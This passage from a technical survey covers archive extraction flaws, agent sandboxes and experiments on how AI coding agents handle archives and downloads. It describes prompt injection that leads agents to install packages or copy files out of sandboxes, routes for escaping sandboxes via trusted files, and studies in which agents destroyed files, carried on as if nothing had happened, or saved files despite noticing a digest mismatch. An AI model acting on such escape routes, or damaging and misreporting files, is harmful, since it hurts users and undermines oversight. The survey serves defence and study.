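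An ordinary call that starts from a handle to the root still obeys `..` and follows links, so the operating system also has to enforce the boundary while it resolves the path. On Linux, `openat2` does this, and GNU tar's developers adopted it in 2025. The program gives it a directory handle, a path and a set of rules. Under the rule `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the call fails if any step of the lookup leaves the directory, so it accepts `docs/../notes.txt` but rejects `../notes.txt`. The rule also rejects every absolute path and every link with an absolute target, even if the target is inside the directory.

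The kernel, the core of the operating system, applies these rules as it opens the file, so there is no gap between the check and the open for a race. If someone moves directories during the open and the kernel can't confirm that a `..` stayed inside the allowed directory, the call returns an error and the program may try again. A safe installer retries a few times and then gives up, because falling back to an ordinary open would let an attacker bring back the race by causing errors.

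`openat2` requires Linux 5.6 or later, and glibc, the usual C library on Linux, has no ready-made function for it. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` alone still allows the lookup to enter another file system mounted inside the directory, but adding `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` prevents this. `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` refuses all symbolic links, which suits a directory that should not contain any. None of these rules detects hard links. Because `openat2` only opens files, a program that renames or deletes something must first open the parent directory safely and then act on a single name inside it.

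The Go programming language offers a more convenient version. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) introduces `os.Root`, a type that represents an open directory and has methods for creating, opening and removing files beneath it. These methods follow only links that stay inside the directory, and on Windows they also refuse reserved names such as `NUL`. Neil recommends `os.Root` for archive extractors and any other program that joins a fixed directory to a file name from outside. It doesn't suit a command that lets its user save a file anywhere.

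Go's documentation warns that `os.Root` does not block mounted directories, the special files under `/proc` or device files. `os.Root` has also had flaws. OSV's *TOCTOU permits root escape on Linux* (2026), from April, describes a race in the method that changes a file's permissions. Go used an option meant to stop Linux from following links, but the system call silently ignored it. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026), from July, describes a simpler mistake, in which a slash at the end of a link's name made `os.Root` follow the link outside its directory. Go fixed this second flaw in versions 1.25.12 and 1.26.5. Handles make the problem much smaller, but developers still have to write and test the code that uses them.

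OpenClaw's developers had a harder task because their program runs on Node, whose file functions generally take paths and have no equivalent of `openat`. They collected their safe file operations in a library called fs-safe. An early version of fs-safe ran a small Python program for operations that Node could not do safely. OpenClaw's *Secure file operations* describes the present design, in which a compiled helper calls `openat2` on Linux and uses comparable methods on macOS and Windows.

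If the helper is unavailable, fs-safe by default falls back to JavaScript checks for many operations. These still reject names that lead outside the root, but they are more vulnerable to race conditions. An administrator can choose a stricter setting that refuses an operation when the helper is unavailable. OpenClaw's documentation says that the library is not a sandbox, and advises anyone who faces hostile users on the same machine to run separate gateways under separate accounts or on separate machines.

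### A safe extraction procedure

Taken together, the advisories lead to a procedure that any harness could follow. The table matches each step with the flaws it prevents.

| Step | Flaw it prevents | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accept only a plain name as the package's identifier | A package name that moves the extraction root | GHSA-qrq5-wjgg-rvqw |
| 2. Open the directory that will hold the package, check it, and keep the handle | A tools directory replaced after the check | GHSA-vhwf-4x96-vqx2 |
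| 3. Create an empty, private staging directory | A symbolic link already under the root | GHSA-jxrq-8fm4-9p58 |
| 4. Unpack every format with one extractor | A format that misses the shared checks | GHSA-77hf-7fqf-f227 |
| 5. Refuse entry names that lead outside the root | Zip Slip | CVE-2026-28486, CVE-2026-28453 |
| 6. Refuse links, devices and pipes | Special entries in tar.bz2 archives | GHSA-77hf-7fqf-f227 |
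| 7. Count entries and bytes while unpacking, and stop at a limit | Archives that fill the disk or memory | GHSA-h89v-j3x9-8wqj, GHSA-77hf-7fqf-f227 |
| 8. Write each file through a handle to the staging directory | A parent directory swapped before the write | GHSA-r54r-wmmq-mh84 |
| 9. Inspect the files, then move the package into place through the handle from step 2 | A destination replaced during installation | GHSA-vhwf-4x96-vqx2 |

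If any step fails, the installer deletes the staging directory. It writes nothing to the package's destination until the last step, so an earlier failure leaves nothing to undo there.

File permissions protect the staging directory from other users but not from other programs running under the installer's account, which often include the commands an agent runs. The harness should therefore put the directory outside the workspace, somewhere the agent's sandbox can't reach. The directory should also be on the same file system as the destination, because a program can rename a directory only within one file system. Otherwise the installer has to copy the files, again through handles.

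The limits depend on what the archive is for. An example in fs-safe's documentation allows an archive of up to 256 MB, with up to 50,000 entries, 512 MB of extracted data and 256 MB for any one file. A skill installer can set much lower limits, because ClawHub limits a whole skill to 50 MB.

Refusing links is the step most likely to break a legitimate package. Software archives often use links to give one library several names, and llama.cpp needs these names when it starts. OpenClaw's extractor skips the links in llama.cpp's archives, and the installer then recreates the necessary names as ordinary files inside the installation directory. This takes extra code for each package, but it keeps the general rule simple. A harness that mostly unpacks documents and data will rarely need an exception.

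For a new package, the last step can be a single rename that fails if the destination already exists. Other programs then find either the complete package or nothing. To update a package, the installer can move the old directory aside, move the new one into place, and restore the old one if the second move fails. Since version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw instead merges files from TAR and tar.bz2 archives into the destination with safe file opens. Merging works when the destination contains other files that must stay, but an interruption could leave a mixture of old and new files.

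### How serious the flaws were

None of these flaws lets a stranger take over an OpenClaw machine just by sending it a message. GCVE says that receiving messages and running the gateway normally do not trigger the Zip Slip flaw. Someone has to run an install command on an untrusted archive. For the plugin-name flaw, OSV notes that an operator may install plugins on a different machine from the gateway, which reduces the exposure further.

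Some of the published scores ignore these conditions. OSV's advisory on TAR extraction gives 8.1 out of 10 and counts user action as a requirement. OSV's *CVE-2026-28453* (2026), a second record for the same flaw, gives 9.8, as if no user action were needed. The 9 March assessment by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, is more restrained. It appears in GCVE's *Zip Slip Path Traversal in TAR Archive Extraction* (2026) and lists no known exploitation, a partial impact, and an attack that would be hard to automate.

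The scores for the ZIP race differ even more in their assumptions. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) gives 7.5, assuming an attacker anywhere on the network who needs no privileges. VulnCheck's *Arbitrary File Write via ZIP Extraction Parent Symlink Race Condition* gives 5.8, assuming an attacker who already has an account on the machine and has to carry out a difficult attack. VulnCheck's assumptions fit the flaw much better, because the attacker has to swap a directory on that machine at the right moment. On a single-user laptop, a program that can swap the directory can often write to the target file directly. The race matters more on a shared server, or where a sandboxed program can change part of a directory tree that a more privileged installer uses.

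The need for user action protects an agent less than it protects ordinary software. OpenClaw's agent can run commands, so a prompt injection might lead it to run the install command itself. Whether the injection succeeds depends on the harness's approval rules. A harness should ask the user before installing anything from outside, and should show the package's source as well as its name.

The number of advisories is also a poor measure of how careless OpenClaw's developers were. One researcher, tdjackey, reported the existing-link flaw and both races, and such flaws are hard to find unless someone looks for them. A project with few advisories may have safer code, or nobody may have examined its installer this closely. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaws quickly and added tests for several. They were slower to apply each repair to every format and directory, so some later advisories repeat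 earlier ones in a new place.

### The registry's side: prompts.chat

A registry, the site from which users download packages, can also cause Zip Slip. prompts.chat, a public site for sharing prompts and skills, offers a skill's files as a ZIP archive. According to NVD, the site did not check the file names in skills, so a name with `../` could end up in the archive. Unpacking the archive with a vulnerable tool could overwrite a file that the user's shell runs at startup.

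The attacker in this case would only need to supply a file name as text, and a site that users had reason to trust would put it into an archive. The flaw, CVE-2026-22661, affected all versions of prompts.chat before a code change that NVD dates to 25 March 2026, and the public record followed on 3 April. VulnCheck's *prompts.chat Path Traversal via Skill File Handling* credits Mehmet Ince with the discovery and gives the flaw a score of 8.6. That seems high for a flaw that does harm only if the user's extraction tool is also flawed.

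A check at the registry protects users of old or careless tools, and it is easy to apply because the registry can reject a bad name at upload. Like PyPI's rules for ZIP files, it doesn't cover archives from elsewhere. Verifying a download can also miss bad names. Before unpacking a plugin from ClawHub, OpenClaw's installer compares the archive with the digest that the registry publishes, if the package supports this. The comparison detects changes made in transit, but the digest would still match if the registry had packed a bad name into the archive.

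## What sandboxes contain and what they let through, 2025 to 2026

A path check protects only the code that calls it. PraisonAI and OpenClaw both had sound checks, but some of their own code skipped them. An agent that can run shell commands can also reach files without using the file tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files or of flaws that would allow it. In 77 of these, shell commands got around the restrictions on the file tools.

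A sandbox limits which files a process can open. The operating system enforces the limit on every request, whichever tool or library makes it, and any program the process starts inherits the limit. If a developer forgets a path check or gets it wrong, the mistake can damage only files the process is allowed to write. Those usually include the whole project, so path checks are still worth having.

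Some harnesses filter the text of shell commands instead, which is much less reliable. To prevent deletion, a filter has to recognise `rm`, `unlink`, Python's `os.remove` and many other ways of deleting a file. A harmless-looking build command can also run a script that deletes files. Zhong and colleagues attributed 52 reports partly to such filters. Written rules for the model are weaker still, because the model can ignore them. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* recommends using a sandbox, or a program that checks each tool call, to enforce any rule that must hold.

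### What happens to a stray write

Suppose an agent's workspace is `/work/app`, its file tool has no path check, and the model supplies the name `../notes.txt`. Without a sandbox, the tool overwrites the user's `/work/notes.txt`. The table shows what each form of protection does if it allows writes only to `/work/app`.

| Protection | Result of the stray write | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
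| Operating-system write rules | Fails with an error | Everything in `/work/app` |
| Read-only mount of everything else | Fails with an error | Everything in `/work/app` |
| Container | Usually creates a file inside the container | Host directories shared as writable |
| Virtual machine | Creates a file on the virtual machine's disk | Folders shared with the host |
| Disk quota | Succeeds if there is space left | Every file the account can write |

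Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a process restrict which directories it can use. On macOS, a harness can do the same with a profile for Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. If a tool tries to use a directory that isn't allowed, it gets an error, which the harness can pass to the model so that it can try another path. A process can tighten its Landlock rules but not loosen them, so the harness has to restart the process to give it more access.

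Many agents on Linux use bubblewrap, a program that starts a command with its own view of the file tree. The harness chooses which directories appear in that view and mounts some read-only. Agents often combine bubblewrap with seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks selected system calls.

A container shares the host's kernel but has its own file tree, so the stray write succeeds there without touching the user's file. The agent may then report that it has saved the notes, but the user won't find them. If the user has shared their home directory with the container, a stray write there changes the real files. Sharing the socket that controls Docker, the most common container software, is worse. Anthropic warns that this effectively gives the agent access to the host.

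A virtual machine also has its own kernel, so a flaw in the host's kernel is harder to reach from inside. A virtual machine takes more memory and setup than a container, and a shared folder is just as exposed in either. Most of these forms of sandbox also fail to stop a write through an existing hard link to a file outside the permitted directory.

A disk quota limits how much a process can write, but not where. It helps against archives that expand to fill the disk. However, traditional Unix quotas count usage by account, so an agent running under the user's account would use up the user's own allowance. Putting the workspace on a separate, fixed-size volume avoids this.

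### Current defaults

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can edit files and run commands in the workspace without asking, but needs approval to write elsewhere or use the network. OpenAI recommends read-only mode for directories that aren't under version control. Willison found in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) that Codex used Landlock and seccomp on Linux in November 2025. It now uses bubblewrap and seccomp.

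Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in October 2026. When turned on, it covers shell commands and the programs they start. The file tools run outside it and follow Claude Code's own permission rules, so a sandbox rule that stops a shell command from reading a file doesn't stop the file tools from reading it. The University of Vermont tells its staff and students that the most common mistake is assuming the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default, although an administrator can make it refuse to start.

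Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, sandboxes the agent's terminal by default. The table compares the three, with Claude Code's sandbox turned on.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writable directories | Workspace and temporary directories | Working directory, a temporary directory and any the user adds | Project directories |
| Protected inside them | `.git`, `.agents`, `.codex` | Agent settings, shell startup files, editor settings, Git hooks and configuration | `.git` |
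| Network | Off | New domains need approval | Off |
| Windows | Its own sandbox | Only inside WSL2 | Only inside WSL |

In spring 2026, Zhong and colleagues compared six agent harnesses and found that only Codex and Cursor enabled a sandbox by default. If a command failed inside the sandbox, both could ask the user to run it again outside it.

### A boundary the model could move

An operating system enforces whatever rules the harness gives it, so those rules must not come from the model. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532*, published in September 2025, describes a flaw in Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex, that let such rules come from the model.

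A model can specify the working directory for a command, for instance to run the tests in one part of a project. Codex CLI could mistakenly use that directory as the root of the area where the sandbox allowed writes, and the sandbox would then enforce the wrong boundary. If a user started a session in `/work/app` and the model chose `/home/ana` as the working directory, commands could write anywhere in `/home/ana` that the user's account could. The bug did not affect the block on network access.

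The flaw affected versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0. Version 0.39.0 takes the boundary from the directory where the user started the session, converts it to a canonical path and validates it. The model can still choose where a command starts, but that choice no longer affects where the command can write. HiddenLayer's attack on Windsurf also moved the boundary through the model's context.

A project from the internet may also include agent settings that would loosen the sandbox. Claude Code ignores project settings that would turn off the sandbox's file restrictions. Claude can ask to run a failed command again outside the sandbox. A user can forbid this, but until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could override the user's decision.

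Even now, a user who leaves such retries enabled may approve one without realising it. If they have told Claude Code always to allow a certain command, it can also run that command outside the sandbox without asking. The user may have meant only to avoid prompts for routine commands inside the sandbox.

### Transfers across the boundary

A sandbox is of little use if files can't get in or out, and the code that moves them has to run partly on the host. Microsoft describes how this code undermined a sandbox in Semantic Kernel, its agent framework. The SessionsPythonPlugin let an agent run Python in a cloud sandbox with its own file system, and functions on the host copied files to and from the sandbox.

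In the .NET version, an attribute on the download function made it available to the model as a tool, which Microsoft says was an accident. The function's arguments included the path where the host would save the file, and nothing checked that path. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to make the agent copy a file from the sandbox to anywhere the host process could write, including the Windows Startup folder, without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox itself.

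Microsoft repaired the flaw, CVE-2026-25592, in two parts:

1. It removed the attribute, so the model can no longer call the download function.
2. For developers who call the function from their own code, it added a check that works out the full path and compares it with a list of permitted directories.

The first change stops the attack by itself, while the second protects an application whose own code passes on a path from outside. Microsoft calls this step canonicalisation, but the .NET function it uses, `Path.GetFullPath`, only removes `..` and does not follow symbolic links. Developers should therefore permit only directories where an attacker can't create links.

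NVD's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) lists version 1.71.0 as the fix. Developers unable to upgrade could add a filter that checked the path before each transfer. The upload function had the opposite flaw in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any path on the host, so an injected instruction could copy private files into the sandbox. Microsoft added similar checks for uploads, but developers have to turn them on.

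For downloads, the host can avoid most of the danger by choosing the directory and generating the file name itself.

### Files that other programs use later

In July 2026 Pillar Security reported that agents in four coding tools could affect the host from inside their sandboxes by writing files that trusted programs outside later used. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that most of the fixes had been released.

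The main defence is to make such files read-only for the agent, even inside the workspace. Git hooks, for example, are scripts in a project's `.git` directory that Git runs at certain moments, such as before a commit. If an agent could write one, the user's next commit might run it outside the sandbox with the user's full rights. Zed therefore doesn't let its agent even request write access to `.git`.

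Claude Code protects a longer list of files: its own settings, skills and hooks, the list of MCP servers, shell startup files, the settings of two families of code editors, and Git's hooks and configuration. It also blocks files that would make Git treat the working directory itself as a repository's internal data. Users can't exempt individual paths and can lift the protection only by turning off all the file restrictions. Codex lets users add their own protections. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes development container settings read-only and blocks access to `.env` files, which often hold passwords.

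To protect a file that doesn't exist yet, Claude Code's sandbox on Linux puts an empty read-only file in its place while a command runs and removes it afterwards. If something kills the session first, the empty file stays behind, and Claude Code may then be unable to save the user's settings. Anthropic also offers the sandbox as a separate program that can enclose all of Claude Code. On Linux, that version lists the files to protect only once, at the start, so it doesn't protect files in projects that the agent downloads or creates later. Anthropic advises users to review such files after an unattended session.

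Protection also interferes with ordinary work. Codex makes all of `.git` read-only, so the agent can't commit its changes without leaving the sandbox. Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration, which allows commits, but `git merge` fails if it has to replace a protected file. The narrower protection seems better for a programming agent, if it covers the right files.

No list can cover everything, because a programming agent has to edit build scripts and tests, and these run code too. The user can run these scripts and tests in the agent's sandbox instead of an ordinary terminal, and should review the agent's changes before using them anywhere else.

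### A file system that can undo an agent's changes

A sandbox does not prevent bad writes to a directory where writing is allowed. Zhong and colleagues proposed a remedy in April 2026, after studying 290 reports of problems in 13 harnesses, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They classified 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without a demonstrated effect.

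Of the 207 incidents and attacks, 44% involved writing, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. The harm reached outside the project in 42% of them. Where the reports gave enough information, in 68% of cases the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

Most of the reports did not involve an attacker. Prompt injection played a part in 21, while the model took a wrong action in 130. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell treats an unquoted `~` as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead.

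People rarely report an agent that worked properly, so these figures don't measure how often agents damage files. The researchers labelled the first 100 reports by hand, then reviewed an agent's labels for the whole set. The percentages are a rough guide to the kinds of harm that users notice and report.

YoloFS is a file system that sits between the agent and the real disk. It is named after "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent act without approval. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and leaves the original alone. The agent sees its changes as if they had taken effect, but only the user can commit them to the real disk or discard them.

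YoloFS works as follows:

1. An in-memory map records where the current version of each changed path is stored. To rename a large file, YoloFS changes the map and doesn't copy the contents.
2. A journal records every change, with a marker after each command.
3. After a command finishes, YoloFS shows the agent which files that command created, changed or deleted.
4. If the agent notices a mistake, it can go back to an earlier marker. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes too, so the agent can return to them and the user can inspect them.

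An agent that has read a password still has it after the command is undone, so YoloFS also controls access to files. By default, it prompts the user before a command accesses their home directory. The command waits for an answer, and YoloFS denies access if none comes in time. The user can save the answer as a lasting rule for that path, which then applies to every program the agent runs. YoloFS stages everything the agent does to files, while OpenClaw's staging directory does something similar for a single archive.

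The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a clean-up script removed the README. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes, but they remained staged, so the user could still reject them.

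In one of those three failures, a deployment script copied the source code to a new directory and then deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. An attacker who understood the task could presumably disguise other changes in the same way, and a hurried user might accept them too. The test projects were deliberately small, with only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected deletions easy to spot. The results may therefore overstate how well an agent would do in a large project.

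They also ran 112 ordinary file tasks. The figures below are for all of them together.

| Agent | Tasks completed | User actions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS roughly halved the interruptions for Claude Code, but Codex, with an ordinary sandbox, needed no more interruptions than YoloFS did. The main advantages of YoloFS over Codex's approach are therefore undo and clearer questions. Codex asked users to approve generated commands of up to 330 characters, while YoloFS asked about a particular file.

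Reading and writing large files with YoloFS took about as long as on a normal Linux disk, and committing more than 100,000 files after building the Linux kernel took an extra 3.5 seconds. A bigger obstacle is that YoloFS needs a special kernel component and supports only two versions of Linux. Git can undo changes on any system, but it doesn't track files outside the project or those the user has told it to ignore. An agent can also delete Git's history if `.git` is writable.

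### Prompts, undo and isolation compared

Approval prompts are easy to add, but they become less effective as users see more of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Most of the approved commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

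A classifier, a separate model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic has made it the default on most of its plans. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which sells the product, and the testers might have taken more care if they had been working on their own code, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Anthropic says the classifier is not an isolation boundary.

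Users do pay attention to some questions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission requests. A harness would do better to ask rarely, and about things a person can judge, such as whether to install a package from a named source or replace a particular file outside the workspace.

Commands inside a sandbox don't need approval, so agents can interrupt users less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Cursor found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies measured different things, but both results suggest that a sandbox can save users time as well as protect them.

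Sandboxes get in the way when a task needs something outside them. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and many database programs can't connect from it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox was too strict for legitimate work or too loose to prevent harm. Some users turn the sandbox off altogether if the harness keeps offering to run failed commands without it. Permitting one more directory or network address is safer than exempting a whole program.

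Undo requires the least user attention while the agent works and the most at the end, when someone has to review the accumulated changes. A person who approves commands without reading them may also approve a list of 200 changed files without reading it. Undo also can't take back a message the agent has sent or a password it has leaked, so it has to be combined with limits on network access and on what the agent can read.

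A command sandbox with protected configuration files and frequent Git commits is a reasonable compromise when a programmer is watching the agent. Anthropic doesn't consider its command sandbox sufficient when nobody is approving actions, because the file tools and MCP servers run outside it. In that case, Anthropic recommends running the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program. The user then has to decide which directories to share, and sharing a fresh copy of the project is safer than sharing the original.

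## How agents open archives and choose file names in experiments, 2025 to 2026

Safe extractors and sandboxes help only if an agent's commands go through them. Since 2025, several research groups have given agents archives, downloads and coding tasks, and recorded which tools the agents chose and what ended up on disk.

### Tools that agents write for themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that change themselves as they work, for instance by storing past experience or writing new tools. They call such a change "misevolution" if it causes unintended harm. In one experiment, an agent wrote a small Python function for one task, stored it, and could reuse it in the next.

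The researchers prepared 25 pairs of tasks, each based on a different type of coding flaw. The first task in a pair was harmless, such as extracting a TAR file into a given folder. The second was similar but riskier, because the file might come from an attacker. The researchers tested eight models on the pairs. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to assess whether the agent had acted safely in each second task, giving it the record of that task and examples of vulnerable code.

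In the TAR example, the agent wrote a function that called `tarfile.extractall` without checking the entry names. It used the same function for the second task, on an archive with an entry that targeted the system's password file.

On average, the judge rated 65.5% of the second tasks unsafe. The rate ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o, and the paper's introduction gives only the highest figure. The stored tool was flawed in about half of the unsafe cases. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent left out a check that the new task needed.

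These rates are rough. Each task pair accounts for four percentage points, and the judge gave the best result to its own model. The agent's instructions also offered a reward for creating helpful tools, which probably led it to write more of them. Most of the pairs did not involve archives, so 65.5% is not a rate of unsafe extraction.

The danger in the TAR example depends on the Python version. Python 3.14, released the month after the paper, uses the `data` filter by default, so the same function would no longer follow such a name. On older versions it still would, although replacing the real password file also requires administrator rights. Upgrading Python can therefore make an agent's stored tools safer even if nobody edits them.

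Models often seem to use plain `extractall` in a first draft. *Fortifying LLM-Based Code Generation with Graph-Based Reasoning on Secure Coding Practices* (2025) gives an example in which a model, asked for a function to unpack an archive, called `extractall` without any checks. After the researchers' method took it through a series of secure coding rules, the model added checks for existing files and path traversal. This single example doesn't show how often models make the mistake.

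A safer default in Python can't stop a tool from doing damage inside a permitted directory. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a function to make two directories identical, partly by deleting any file missing from the source. When the user later asked it to update one settings file in a production directory, the agent reused the function, which would have deleted all the other settings files there. A containment check would have allowed this because the user had named both directories.

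### Archives that expand when an agent opens them

The `data` filter also doesn't limit the total size of the extracted files. A decompression bomb is a small archive that expands enormously when unpacked. Deflate, the compression method in most ZIP files, can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, and nesting archives inside other archives allows much higher ratios. One well-known 42-kilobyte file expands to 4.5 million gigabytes if a program unpacks every layer.

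*Step-Zero Attack* (Qin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when they receive an archive of unknown size. An agent has to open the archive to see what is in it, but opening it may already write to the user's disk. The researchers call this first opening Step Zero.

The researchers combined seven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, with six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In the main experiment, each of the 42 combinations ran once per condition. The prompt contained only a path, such as `./project.zip`, or a web address, and the harness approved every tool call automatically. One program measured the extracted files every 20 milliseconds. Another recorded everything the harness sent to the model, so the researchers could tell whether the disk had filled before the model received any of the archive's contents.

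The main archive looked like a small software project. Its central directory listed one file as 64 bytes, but the file expanded to 8 MiB (one MiB is slightly more than a million bytes). Each hostile archive had a harmless counterpart with the same file names and declared sizes, in which the file was actually 64 bytes. The researchers set a 4 MiB limit on extracted data and did not tell the agents about it.

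Extraction broke the limit in 32 of the 42 runs with the hostile archive and in none with the twin. The twin was far too small to break it, so this comparison only confirms that the hidden data caused the excess. In 26 runs, the agent broke the limit before any file's contents had reached the model. The breach came a median of 2.9 seconds after the agent's first operation on the archive, and the first contents reached the model after a median of 6.0 seconds. In 17 runs, the agent had listed the archive beforehand, but the listing showed the false size.

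Agents extracted the archive in 33 runs, always with `unzip`, and never limited the resources the command could use. `unzip` ignores the size declared in the central directory and writes whatever the compressed data produce. Python's `zipfile` stops at the declared size, so it stayed within the limit when the researchers ran it from a script.

Qin and colleagues ran their further tests with four of the six models in all seven harnesses, which gave 28 runs per test. Even when an archive declared its true size of 8 MiB, agents broke the limit in all 28 runs. In 12 of those runs, the agent had first read a listing that showed the true size. The same four models had also broken the limit in every run of the main experiment, so the other two might have done better.

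Writing 8 MiB does no harm on a modern disk, and many ordinary projects are larger than 4 MiB, so exceeding an arbitrary, unannounced 4 MiB limit is a minor mistake. A person might well have typed the same command. It is more worrying that the agents set no limit of their own. They exceeded 4 MiB in 27 of 28 runs with a 64 MiB file and in all seven runs with a 512 MiB file, one of which wrote 1,024 MiB. The harnesses' default time limits on commands never stopped an extraction. An attacker could evidently choose a size that fills the disk.

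The main result comes from one archive, but two others with different layouts also broke the limit in every run. Automatic approval may have made little difference, because a user who saw a request to run `unzip` on a project, and perhaps a listing of a few kilobytes, would have had no reason to refuse.

How often agents broke the limit depended heavily on the task. They broke it in all 28 runs when asked to extract the project and run its tests, but in only two of 28 when asked for a single configuration value from the archive, which they found every time. These models can evidently read one file without unpacking the rest, but they usually unpacked everything when given only a path. A user who names the file they want can avoid much of the risk.

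### Files saved under the names they came with

In the other half of the study, on file names, Qin and colleagues gave agents web responses and images that specified the file name `project-alpha.txt` but contained text from a different project. The agents had to decode the images with a tool to read them. The prompt was again just an address or a path, with no request to save anything.

In 126 of these runs, the agent had no reliable way to check whether the contents belonged under the declared name. Agents still saved a file under that name in 37 runs, and the contents were wrong in 36 of them. With the harmless twins, agents saved a file under the declared name in 60 of 126 runs. The lower count for mismatched files suggests that some agents noticed the conflicting project names. When the researchers replaced the conflicting text with random characters, agents saved the wrong file as often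 as the right one, in 8 of 28 runs each.

Saving a download under the name it came with is ordinary behaviour, and the researchers count these cases only as exposure to harm. In a stronger test, the input included part of a digest of the correct contents, so an agent could compute the digest of what it had received and compare the two. Wrong saves fell from 11 of 42 runs to 1 for downloads and from 19 of 42 to 1 for images.

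Part of that improvement came from hints in the test. The web address contained the word "digest", and an agent could guess the correct contents from the file name. Without these hints, agents computed the digest in 14 of 28 runs, down from 26, and saved the wrong contents in 7, up from 1.

Agents did worst when the task was to fetch an attachment and save it. The digest did not match, but agents saved the file in 27 of 28 runs and never refused. In 12 of those 27 runs, they had stated that the digest didn't match. Those 12 are easier to defend than the 15 without a warning, because a user may prefer a file with a warning to no file at all. A harness could keep the file available without accepting it by storing it under a temporary name until the user decides.

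The researchers also gave agents a TAR archive containing a README and a file with the same name as a protected file already in the workspace. Extracting the archive overwrote the protected file in 17 of 84 runs. When the same two files came in an ordinary directory, no agent overwrote the protected file in 84 runs. Agents could read the files in the directory in place, but many unpacked the archive first, and `tar` replaces existing files unless it is run with the `-k` option.

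Agents also saved downloads over the protected file, in 9 of 28 runs when the server sent a matching digest with the download and in 5 of 28 without a digest. A digest from the sender can show only that the file arrived as the sender intended. To protect an existing file, the harness needs a digest from someone else or a rule against replacing files without the user's consent.

The download command also affects how a file gets its name. `curl` and `wget` both have options that save a file under the name the server supplies, before the model receives any of the contents. If the agent fetches the same address without those options and sends the output to the screen, the command writes nothing to disk and the harness can still set the name.

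### What a guard can know before extraction

A harness may have a guard, a program that approves or blocks each tool call before it runs. Qin and colleagues prove that such a guard can't separate a hostile archive from a harmless one if it has only matching information about them. The proof has three steps:

1. Two archives have the same visible fields, such as file names and declared sizes, and the agent has seen nothing else of either.
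2. The agent is therefore equally likely to issue any given command for one as for the other.
3. The guard receives the same command and the same fields in both cases, so it blocks both archives with equal probability. This holds even if the guard decides partly at random.

A guard that runs after the contents reach the model can tell the archives apart, but in 26 of the 42 runs the extraction had already used up the disk limit by then. The harness can therefore prevent the damage only by blocking the extraction or limiting what it writes.

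The proof holds only for the fields that the guard reads. In the main archive, the local header gave the true size of 8 MiB, so a guard that read local headers could have caught it. The researchers therefore built a second pair of archives with identical header fields and total length, which a guard can tell apart only by decompressing them.

A guard could refuse both archives without contradicting the proof. Even at Deflate's maximum ratio, 8 MiB of data compresses to about 8 kilobytes, which is strangely large for a file with a declared size of 64 bytes. Refusing every such file would affect few honest users. But an attacker could declare a more plausible size, so the harness would still need a limit during extraction.

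Entry names cause a similar problem for guards that check only the tool call. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, wrote out 12 five-step attacks and tested them against an idealised policy that judged each step separately. The policy missed four attacks. In one, the agent was allowed to extract an archive inside the workspace, and the path traversal name was in the archive rather than in the call.

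### An extractor that counts the bytes

Qin and colleagues built an extractor that does not rely on declared sizes. The first of its two operations, `peek`, decompresses every file and counts the bytes without writing anything, so the agent can learn the real size before deciding what to do. It stops counting once the total passes the limit.

The second, `extract`, works much like the safe extraction procedure drawn from OpenClaw's repairs. It counts the bytes as it writes them to a staging directory and stops if the next piece of data would push the total over the limit, leaving the workspace unchanged. It replaces a protected file only on request.

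The researchers first compared extractors without any model, on ten hostile archives with five attempts each.

| Method | Stayed within 4 MiB | Most data written |
|---|---|---|
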